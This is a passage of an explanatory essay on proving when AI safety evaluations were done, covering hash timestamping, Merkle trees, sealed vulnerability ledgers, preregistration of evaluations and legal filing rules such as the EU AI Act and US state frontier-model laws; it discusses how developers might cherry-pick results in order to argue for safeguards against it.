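Here rᵢ is the new record, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash from the previous link. If the service inserted a false record after number 500, every later hash would change and no longer match the certificates that customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta later founded a company that printed a hash each week in *The New York Times*, so a forger would have had to alter old newspapers in libraries to back-date a file.

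Timestamping services often combine many deposits into a structure called a Merkle tree before they link them. With four hashes A, B, C and D, the service hashes A together with B, hashes C together with D, and then hashes those two results together to get a single "root". The owner of C can prove that C is under the root by showing only D and the combined hash of A and B. For a million deposits, a proof needs only twenty hashes.

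OpenTimestamps, a free service, puts such roots into Bitcoin. Bitcoin's record of payments is itself a chain of linked blocks, and thousands of computers hold copies. The depositor keeps a small proof file that links the original hash to a particular block, and anyone can check the proof against Bitcoin without contacting OpenTimestamps. The dates are imprecise, though, because a new block appears only about every ten minutes and the time written in it can be wrong by an hour or more.

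Web browsers rely on a different kind of public record. A website proves its identity with a certificate. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and made false ones for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates as companies issue them. Each log is a Merkle tree that only grows. The operator regularly signs the latest root, and anyone with an older root can ask for a short proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. The owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. An operator could still show different trees to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

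According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of AI agents, designers could use blockchains, trusted timestamping services or public logs for the same purpose, as long as they state whom the user has to trust. For AI developers, the choice also affects whether outsiders can count their deposits. A public log lists every deposit, whereas an OpenTimestamps proof stays with the depositor, and nobody else has to know it exists.

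### What a stamp proves

If Larkfield seals its report on 10 July and opens it in September, readers know that the file existed by 10 July. They don't know whether the score is right or what other files Larkfield sealed that day. They also don't know who wrote the report, since anyone who gets hold of a file can hash it.

A file may also be much older than its stamp. A company can show that a report is recent by including something nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of that morning's latest Bitcoin block. The company must then have finished the file between that block and the stamp, although it may have run the test months before.

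Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used OpenTimestamps throughout a study of whether official corrections had reached the datasets that developers use to train language models. Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, the measures and some predictions, hashed them with the software, and anchored the hash in Bitcoin. In one collection of EU law, 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could test were missing, and the original error was still there.

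The Bitcoin block came before the first results for four steps, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others. These three steps measured how serious the errors were, how far they had spread on the web, and whether a model trained on legal texts preferred them. Gracia acknowledges that the study's own logs are the only evidence that the plans for these three steps came before the results.

The cause was probably harmless. A hash isn't stamped until it is included in a block, and a quick test can finish before then. But a sceptic could say that Gracia wrote the plans after seeing the first results, and the stamps cannot rule that out. Even a block that came five minutes before the results would not have been much better evidence, because Bitcoin's block times are imprecise. Researchers who want the stamp to prove that the plans came first should wait several hours after the block appears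 before starting the test.

The seal also covers only what was in the file. Gracia's rule for finding errors in the legal collection failed its first check, getting 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia lengthened the rule and tested it on a new sample, where it got all 30 right. The figure of 1,989 depends on the longer rule, which Gracia did not seal. Gracia reports this change, along with several lost bets and failed checks, so readers can judge how much it matters.

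### Eight sealed reports

A dishonest developer can exploit a stamp because it reveals nothing about other files. Suppose a company wants to look as if it understood its model's dangers early. On 10 July, without running any test, it writes eight reports, each with a different invented score, and seals them. In September a government institute tests the model and announces a score of 43 per cent. The company then opens only the report that gives 41 per cent and cites its July date.

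| Log entry | Sealed on | Score in the report | Status in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 10 July | 20% | Sealed |
| 502 | 10 July | 27% | Sealed |
| 503 | 10 July | 34% | Sealed |
| 504 | 10 July | 41% | Open |
| 505 | 10 July | 48% | Sealed |
| 506 | 10 July | 55% | Sealed |
| 507 | 10 July | 62% | Sealed |
| 508 | 10 July | 69% | Sealed |

The hash of the open report matches, and the report did exist in July. If readers accept any score within three points of the institute's, a single invented report covers 7 of the 101 possible whole-number scores. If all scores were equally likely, its score would be accepted 7 per cent of the time. Eight reports spaced seven points apart cover 56 scores, so one of them would be accepted 55 per cent of the time.

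The trick also works with real tests. A developer could run the same test with eight different prompts or sets of safeguards, seal all the results, and later open only the one that suited its purpose.

If the company had used OpenTimestamps, nobody outside would learn about the other seven reports. A public log that names its depositors would show entries 501 to 508 under the company's name, with one open and seven sealed. Readers couldn't see the sealed scores, but they could ask for them, and a refusal would make the open report far less convincing. A company that had honestly tried eight sets of safeguards could open all eight entries.

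The log would need rules to stop companies from getting round the count. A company might deposit the spare reports through a law firm, so a report should support the company's claim only if the company deposited it under its own verified name. A company might also put all eight hashes into a Merkle tree and deposit only the root. The log would then show one entry, and the company could later prove that the 41 per cent report was in the tree without disclosing the other seven. To prevent this, the log could count an entry as open only when the depositor publishes the complete file behind it, which for the root would be the list of eight hashes.

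Eight deposits would be easy to notice on a day with few other files but easy to miss among thousands of routine ones, so each entry should carry a public label naming the model and the test.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

Anthropic already seals some of its findings. By April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and more than 99 per cent of them still had no fix. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could not describe most of these flaws without helping attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they instead published fifteen hashes of reports and working attacks, and promised to release each file within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software. They note that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Readers can rule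 out an empty file, because it always has the same hash, but they cannot rule out a page of gibberish.

Anthropic has since turned the practice into a public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) at first gives only a hash and a date for each finding. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has notified the software's maintainers, and names the project when the agreed period of secrecy ends. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how readers can then download the original file and check it against the hash. Anthropic doesn't list a salt among the file's contents, but it does list a technical description and steps to reproduce the flaw, which nobody is likely to guess word for word.

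The ledger would show if a company had sealed eight reports and opened only one, because Anthropic never removes a hash. If its staff edit a report, the new version gets a new entry and the old entry is marked as withdrawn. But the ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, including false alarms.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic runs the ledger itself and takes each "date committed" from its own records. It warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A reader who wants independent proof would need an old copy of the page. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by anchoring the whole ledger with OpenTimestamps every day.

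A harder case arose on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a new signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Those attacks did not affect any system in use. This time the companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and "exact discovery timelines", and included no hash in their statement.

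Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company was first, whether the two found the same weaknesses, or how long each waited before telling the government. The companies say they reported "promptly", which readers cannot check. If each company had sealed its first internal report, it could later prove that it knew about the weaknesses by a certain date, without giving attackers useful information in the meantime.

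A public entry might still have revealed too much. Anyone watching the log would have known that one of the companies had found something, and they could have learned where to look from a label such as "cryptography". Reilly warns that the timing of sealed entries can also be revealing, since a burst of suspensions exposes an incident before anyone announces it. He suggests depositing in batches on a fixed schedule. If the company kept an OpenTimestamps proof to itself, outsiders wouldn't know that a finding existed. But they also wouldn't know how many reports there were, so the company could seal eight and open only one. For the most dangerous findings, a trusted outside body might have to keep the count in private.

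The discovery also raises the question of how long a seal lasts, because timestamps depend on cryptography too. Someone who can forge a timestamping service's signature can backdate records. Linked hashes are safer, since the forger would also have to match the copies that other people hold. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. One of these, SLH-DSA, is built mainly from ordinary hash functions, so hashes are probably safe from these weaknesses. Any hash function may still weaken over several decades. Reilly's solution is a "bridging record", timestamped under both the old hash function and a stronger new one, that joins the end of the old register to the start of a new register using the stronger hash.

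### A proposed register of AI systems

Reilly's proposal combines these methods in a single register. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Reilly, who works for a consulting firm in Florida, wrote it alone and hopes it will become a standard. The draft's file name carries Reilly's name instead of a working group's, which suggests that no group has adopted it. The draft is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027.

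The register would cover AI systems in use, not training runs. An organisation would publish each system's purpose, the model behind it and how closely people supervise it. It would seal more sensitive items separately, such as where it processes data and the dates and hashes of its evaluation reports. A regulator could ask to see one item without seeing the rest. The names of the sealed items would stay public, so readers would know which items the organisation had withheld.

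The operator would link the entries in a chain, publish the latest hash at least once a day, and get an outside timestamp for it. It would also have to publish a new hash immediately after an incident. The draft forbids anyone checking the record from calling it verified if the outside timestamp is missing, because the dates would then rest on the operator's word alone. Developers might one day keep similar records of training. Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a signed, append-only record of training steps on models with up to two billion parameters in *Training Witnesses*.

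Reilly acknowledges that a register cannot detect a system that an organisation never enters. The draft therefore asks the operator to sign a statement, preferably every three months, saying what the register covers, how the operator looked for missing systems, and which gaps it knows about. An auditor who later found an unlisted system could compare it with that statement. The operator could still lie, but Reilly argues that a register can at least "make the lie fixed in time and attributable".

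For evaluations, the matching document would be a signed list of all the tests a developer intends to run. Such a list is much more useful if the developer deposits it before having any results to choose from.

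## The case for registering evaluations before they are run

A preprint's date shows when its authors had a result, but not how many other results they never posted. In medicine, doctors are supposed to enter a clinical trial in a public registry before they enrol the first patient, naming the treatment, the number of patients and the outcome they will measure. The entry stays there whether or not the treatment works, so anyone can look up a trial that ended years ago and see whether its results are missing.

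Preregistration means depositing the plan of a test before running it. Its supporters think a register of planned evaluations would suit AI safety better than an archive of finished reports. A company would enter the model, the test and the date by which it will report, so after that date anyone could also see if the report was missing.

### How medicine came to require registration

The US government opened its clinical trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had run at least five trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents and published only one. The company settled two months later without admitting wrongdoing. That September a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced a registration rule. Their journals would publish a trial that began enrolling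 after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the day the first patient joined (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*).

Congress added a legal duty in 2007, and detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. As *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains, the law covers only some trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. It excludes the earliest drug trials (phase 1) and studies of behavioural treatments. Sponsors of covered trials must register them and generally submit results within a year of completion.

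Registration seems to have changed what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 found one. Ordinary care also improved over those years, which made the benefit of new treatments harder to show, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

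### How well researchers comply

Many researchers still register trials late or not at all. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease from 2017 to 2021. Researchers registered 249 of them on time and 63 late, and did not register the other 50.

Blanco and colleagues studied 176 trials submitted to The BMJ between 2019 and 2021 that did not meet the editors' registration rule. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, by a median of 193 days. By the time of the study, 155 of the 176 had appeared in other journals, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the rule. Only about a sixth of the published papers disclosed the registration problem.

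Some researchers register a trial late, then change its recorded start date so that the registration looks punctual. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* examined old versions of 11,908 registry entries and found such changes in 235 of them, or 2 per cent. About two-thirds of the changes were made after the trial had ended. The study could detect them because the registry, like arXiv, keeps earlier versions.

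Registering a study on time doesn't guarantee that the paper will report what the researchers planned. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals around the end of 2015. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the main outcomes the researchers had specified, and 58 papers had discrepancies that Goldacre's team thought needed a correction.

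Registries are best at exposing unreported results. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), found that 29.6 per cent of the trials highly likely to fall under the reporting law had no results in the registry. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency did not say what period it examined. In Europe, sponsors posted only 48 per cent of results within the legal time limit, according to Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026).

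The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, it had imposed no such fines in the previous five years. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and in October it sent formal notices to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Even a weakly enforced law may help. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results in the registry for 46 per cent of 1,091 trials, compared with 77 per cent in earlier research on trials that US mandates covered. The two groups differ in other ways, so the law may not account for the whole gap.

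This is a poor record for a rule that is more than twenty years old. But the FDA could calculate that 29.6 per cent of trials were missing results only because it had a list of trials. No such list exists for AI evaluations, so nobody can calculate the same figure for them. Journal editors also had leverage over researchers, who badly wanted to publish in their journals, whereas AI companies can release a model without publishing in a journal.

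### The lowest of ten runs

A developer can get a reassuring score without faking anything. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier, has 100 independent tasks that test whether a model can break into computer networks. It rules out concern if the model passes fewer than 45 per cent of them. The model's true pass rate is 50 per cent, so an accurate result would be above that threshold.

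Scores vary from run to run because the model sometimes solves a task and sometimes doesn't. The usual size of this variation, called the standard error, depends on the true pass rate p and the number of tasks n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05

That is 5 percentage points. A single run has about a 14 per cent chance of falling below 45. But if Larkfield runs the whole test ten times, the lowest score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate:

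50 − (1.54 × 5) ≈ 42

The chance that at least one of the ten runs falls below 45 per cent is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77 per cent. If one does, Larkfield can publish that genuine score and say that the model is safe. The highest of the ten scores would average about 58 per cent, and the company could quote it to customers who want a capable model.

If Larkfield had registered a plan to run the test ten times and report the average, the extra runs would have made the result more reliable. The average would have had a standard error of 1.6 points and would have fallen below 45 per cent less than once in a thousand attempts.

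The example assumes that the model has an even chance on every task, or that each run uses fresh tasks. Real tests often repeat the same tasks, some easy for the model and others hard, so scores vary less. If the model had an 80 per cent chance on half the tasks and a 20 per cent chance on the rest, the lowest of ten runs would average about 44 per cent, which is still below the threshold.

Developers can also change the test between runs, which may move the score much further than chance does. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a number mentioned earlier pull a later estimate towards it. She created 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules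 for unusual answers. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people usually score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias.

Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions. Vaccaro offers the spread only as an illustration, but it shows why a plan to "test the model for anchoring" restricts the researcher very little.

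### What the AI proposals fix in advance

Vaccaro's template is for experiments that treat AI agents like participants in a psychology study. Researchers copy every prompt into the plan word for word, because small changes in wording can change the answers. They also say how they will handle refusals and garbled replies. To show that a result holds across several models, they must list all the models first and report on every one.

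Researchers who register an evaluation can still adapt it as they go, provided they write down the rule beforehand. For instance, a plan might specify that they will give the model a longer context if it scores below 20 per cent in a pilot, and switch to harder questions if it scores above 90 per cent.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a broader six-phase procedure for any AI evaluation, aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams. A team decides what it wants to learn, chooses its methods and writes a project plan, then deposits all of this in a repository that records the date before collecting the full data. After the analysis, it files a final report beside the plan and explains every departure from it. The plan can stay private or go only to a trusted outside body, which would suit tests whose details could help attackers.

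The Discovery Certification Protocol has the narrower purpose of checking whether an AI research agent's result depended on the experiments it ran. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*. They give fresh agents the same starting information but withhold the experimental results. If any of them reaches the same score within a small margin, the original agent's claim fails. Registration comes before the original agent starts work. The rules also address the problem of ten runs, since a procedure that makes k attempts and keeps the best counts as one attempt of size k. Every audit that begins uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it.

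| Fixed in advance | Vaccaro's template | PREP-Eval | Discovery Certification Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, or a hash for open weights | Name and version where available | Registered model, the same for the fresh agents |
| Tools | Full prompts and any system for retrieving documents | Test methods and software | Tools, interface and starting information |
| Budget | Limits on text, time and retries | Money, staff and computing power | Resources for each attempt |
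| Stopping rule | Rules for moving between stages | No separate entry | Number of attempts and when to stop |
| Analysis | Main outcome, statistical test, threshold and exclusions | Measures, statistics and treatment of uncertainty | Pass mark, statistics and allowance for error |

PREP-Eval lacks a stopping rule, so a Larkfield team could register the model, the 100 tasks and the 45 per cent threshold, and still rerun the test until a score fell below the threshold. A reviewer might object, but the team would not have broken its plan.

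None of the three has been fully tried on a safety evaluation. Vaccaro tested how much results vary, but not whether the template reduces the problem. Carro and colleagues applied PREP-Eval to five studies already published by other researchers and to one hypothetical case. This shows that the forms can accommodate different kinds of test, but not that filling them in changes anyone's behavior.

Ning and colleagues ran their protocol on their own computers, without the independent authority that a formal certificate requires. In two audits using real data, one about yachts and the other about radar signals, none of 96 fresh agents matched the original result. In another part of the yacht audit, the team could analyse only 59 of 60 planned comparisons, so under the registered rules that part was "inconclusive". In an ordinary paper, they might have dropped the missing comparison and reported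 the other 59.

AI researchers have barely begun to preregister evaluations. Ghosh and colleagues included a preregistration field in their evaluation cards and found it empty for all 635 benchmarks they checked. The UK AI Security Institute is an exception. According to Carro and colleagues, it has said that preregistration speeds up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

### Rehearsing in private

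The most serious objection is that a company can run the test first and register it afterwards. A drug company cannot easily do this, because it would need to recruit hundreds of patients and treat them for months, and doctors and ethics committees would know. But Larkfield could run its 100 tasks ten times overnight, choose the settings that produced 42 per cent, and then register those settings as its plan.

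Medicine has this problem even though its tests are expensive. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* identified 39 COVID-19 trials that researchers had registered late, 11 of them after the study had ended. Patients' enrolment dates showed that these trials were registered late, but the only record that an AI company ran an evaluation before registering it may be in the company's own computer logs.

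Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. She replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions without anyone noticing. She also points out that registering reviews that combine published studies is now widely accepted, even though reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing. Her argument shows that researchers need some restraint, but a registry provides it only if outsiders can detect or prevent trial runs done before registration.

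One remedy is to have researchers attest, as in Vaccaro's template, that they have not begun collecting data, and state how many prompts and models they tried while preparing. Honest companies would disclose useful information, and a false statement would give a whistleblower something definite to contradict. But people sign inaccurate statements. When The BMJ asked researchers whose trials were registered late whether they had registered in advance, 60 of the 72 who answered said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, and these were all trials with a known problem, so the figure is not a general rate of dishonesty. However, readers of Larkfield's declaration could not check it against public dates, as the journal could with these answers.

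Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan and request changes before the test. A company that had already run the original test would then have to run the revised one, and its earlier favorable score would no longer count. But it could still do a practice run of the revised test after the review, unless the reviewers also controlled when the official test began.

A stronger safeguard is to keep the tasks away from the developer. In GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an outside administrator chooses the tests and stops the developer from running them until it has committed to a prediction of the results. Ning and colleagues likewise want an independent authority to hold the sealed test. Larkfield could still practise on similar tasks, but it could not pick its lowest score on the real ones.

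The outsiders need enough independence to make this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on confidential access, and argues that auditors should be able to set their own measures. If the model runs on Larkfield's servers, the company may also be able to read the secret tasks as they arrive, so the administrator would need new tasks for the next model or a computer that Larkfield cannot monitor.

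When a test has to run before the analysis is settled, an outside body can keep the results sealed until the developer has fixed its plan. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a similar arrangement. Researchers register the problem, the data and the measures before training a model, then register the method after training but before opening the test data. For Larkfield, an institute could hold the ten scores until the company had committed to reporting their average and to a threshold of 45 per cent. Sealing the scores prevents the company from choosing an analysis to suit them, but it does nothing about earlier private runs on the same tasks, and everyone has to trust the institute not to leak them.

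Researchers who study public models can also register a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the correct answer should have been the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, looking for combinations that gave a false result. On the next eligible model, the false result disappeared in 73.9 per cent of cases for the first task and 72.7 per cent for the second.

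They also registered their own prediction on 25 March 2026, before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on Grok. The sample is small, but this is a real trial of preregistration with AI models, and it went well.

A developer would get less protection from the same method. Larkfield could register its test before training ended but still rehearse on a checkpoint saved the previous week. That checkpoint would probably behave much more like the finished model than Grok behaves like a rival's model. When Thomas and colleagues restricted the test to successive models from one company, the protection fell, though it still worked at least half the time. Outsiders also cannot see when private weights were created, as they can with a public release, because a file may be older than its timestamp.

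### Looking for dangers nobody has predicted

Some of the most important safety tests begin without a hypothesis. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and they change their approach as they learn. They do this largely to find failures they couldn't have listed in advance. Carro and colleagues accept that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to purely exploratory work and to tests on very short deadlines. Vaccaro proposes letting researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory and confirm the surprising ones in a separate registered test.

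Whether an evaluation was registered matters less when it finds a dangerous capability. If a tester gets a model to break out of a secure computer once, the model can do it, however many attempts came before. The company should report that result at once, without waiting to register a follow-up. The follow-up can then measure how often the model succeeds on tasks the testers did not use in the original search.

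A claim that a model *cannot* do something depends on the number of attempts. Ning and colleagues use a standard formula for the highest success rate that is still plausible after n independent attempts with no successes:

highest plausible rate = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted risk of error. With a risk of 1 per cent and 96 failed attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 4.7 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 96 attempts would all fail 38 per cent of the time, and millions of users would make many more than 96 attempts. The calculation is also invalid if the company made 200 attempts and left out the ones that succeeded, so registering the number of attempts matters far more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one.

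Developers can register the size of an evaluation even when it is an open-ended search. Larkfield could not say in June what its red team would find, but it could commit twenty testers for 500 hours, define what counted as a serious failure, and promise a report by 1 September. The testers would still be free to follow any lead, and anyone reading the register could ask why if the report missed its deadline.

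## The case for official registers backed by law

A developer can stay out of a voluntary archive, seal nothing and register none of its tests, and outsiders can do little except complain. A government can require the developer by law to file and can fine it for lying. Governments already do this with drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials, and several have begun to do it with AI. So far, though, the required AI filings record little about when a company trained or tested a model.

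### A national register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a central register of its most capable models. A developer would have to enter a model before giving the public access to it, and check or update the entry twice a year. The entry would name the company and a contact person, and give the model's size, the computation used to train it, the amount, type and source of the training data, and a rough description of its design and hardware. The company would also describe its security measures and report the results of any evaluations it had run.

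McKernon and colleagues want a light system that collects what developers already know, so that officials can find the models a later law might cover and know whom to call when something goes wrong. Companies would not need a licence or have to pass a standard test, because McKernon and colleagues think methods for testing AI are too immature for such requirements.

McKernon and colleagues draw on registers in other industries. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, companies register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and supply safety data. The US Federal Select Agent Program keeps a database of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, and inspects them to confirm what they file. The FDA lets a drug company register different strengths of the same medicine together, and McKernon and colleagues would likewise let a developer group similar models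 into a family. A new version would need its own full entry only if it exceeded the rest of the family by, for example, 20 per cent in size, computation or data.

Several of the older registers start earlier in a product's life. Companies must register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before manufacture, and nuclear regulators review a plant from the design stage. McKernon and colleagues would register AI models just before release, because a developer cannot report its final computation or test results any sooner and because many models never reach the public. They concede that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals its weights, and they expect governments to want earlier information eventually. An entry's date on their register would show that training had finished by then, but not when it began.

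Companies that broke the rule would face fines set as a percentage of their annual turnover. Business customers would also have to check that a model is registered before using it, much as US pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. An unregistered model would then be hard to sell. Customers would need to see part of the register, but the sensitive parts would stay confidential.

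### Telling the government before training starts

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" and to be open about how they did it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, works out what that promise could mean in practice. Before a large run, a company would describe the data and give the expected start and end dates, amount of computation and level of model ability. It would also say where the computers are, how it protects them, how it will watch for surprises during training, and which teams will test the model and for how many weeks.

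Officials could check some of these figures against one another. Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier sections, used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations between 2 March and 29 May, or 89 days. That requires an average of

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (89 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

If Larkfield had declared a computing cluster that could sustain only 2 × 10¹⁹, the run would have taken about twice as long, so either the dates would be wrong or the company would have left out some of its computers. Belfield suggests similar comparisons with the size of the dataset and the model's expected ability, because researchers have found fairly regular relationships between what goes into a training run and how well the model performs. After the run, officials could also check whether the testers got the weeks they were promised.

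Belfield would make some of this public and give the rest only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. For example, a company could say publicly that its security was adequate and give the government the details. Whether to publish the dates is harder to decide, because advance notice would help schools, employers and testing institutes prepare but would also help competitors guess when a product was coming. Belfield does not say which consideration should prevail.

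The United States briefly had a rule of this kind under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the government about ongoing or planned training of certain powerful models using more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover activity planned for the next six months. These would have given officials something close to a register of training runs, though McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports too frequent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

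### What developers must file in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the only current filing rule that refers directly to training. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model's abilities are great enough to pose a "systemic risk". The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which summarises the law as of 27 July 2026, gives the same limit. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August, according to a notice reposted by the Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

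Three US states have passed laws on frontier models: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place most duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, with some duties added in 2028.

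The table follows the statutory texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025; unofficial copy), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | What triggers a filing | Deadline | Public? | Maximum penalty if false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | Notice private; the Commission publishes a list of models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
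| All three states | Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model | Day of release | Yes, on the developer's website | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| All three states | Assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or another schedule | No | As above |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | No | $1 million |
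| New York, Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York, Illinois | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | From 1 January 2027; renewed every two years in New York and yearly in Illinois | The state lists the companies | $1,000 a day |

The last row comes closest to what most people would call a register. New York opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a new office called DIGIT will run it. A week later the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the law that creates the register, requires the company's names,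 offices, main owners and contacts, but not a list of models or training runs.

The fines have gaps too. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and must report incidents, but the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If Larkfield wrote that it had finished its biology test before release but actually finished it afterwards, it would probably break this rule. A wrong start date for training might not break it, because the date need not mislead anyone about a risk.

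### Which filings date a training run

Suppose Larkfield counts as large, sells its model in Europe and had to follow all four laws in full in 2026. If training ran at a steady rate, the model passed 10²⁵ operations on 4 March and 10²⁶ on 31 March. Larkfield finished testing on 10 July and released the model on 20 July.

Under EU law, Larkfield would have to notify the Commission by 18 March at the latest. The notice would probably be due sooner, because a company plans its computing budget before a run and so knows in advance that it will pass the threshold. Under the state laws, Larkfield would become a frontier developer as soon as it started a run that it intended to take past 10²⁶ operations, but starting the run would not require it to file a report on it. The first public document about the model would be due on 20 July, more than four months after training began.

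That document must give the release date and summarise the company's risk assessments and their results. The laws don't require the company to say when it carried out those assessments, so a reader could not tell whether Larkfield finished its biology test ten days or ten hours before release. An incident report must give the date of the incident, and the state also knows when it received the report. The quarterly summaries might mention the model before release if Larkfield's staff were already using it, but the laws do not require them to include the training dates.

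So only the EU notice relates to the run itself, and it dates when the run passed a threshold or when the company realised that it would. A notice sent in February based on a plan would look the same whether training began in March or in June. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model. The Commission's AI Office can request these records, but the developer holds them until it does.

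Some runs may fall outside even these rules, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own researchers could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission. State laws would require only summaries of any assessments the company had made of the risk from internal use.

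### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force the longest of the three state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement it. The study describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. This arrangement is meant to gather evidence for later policy while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules.

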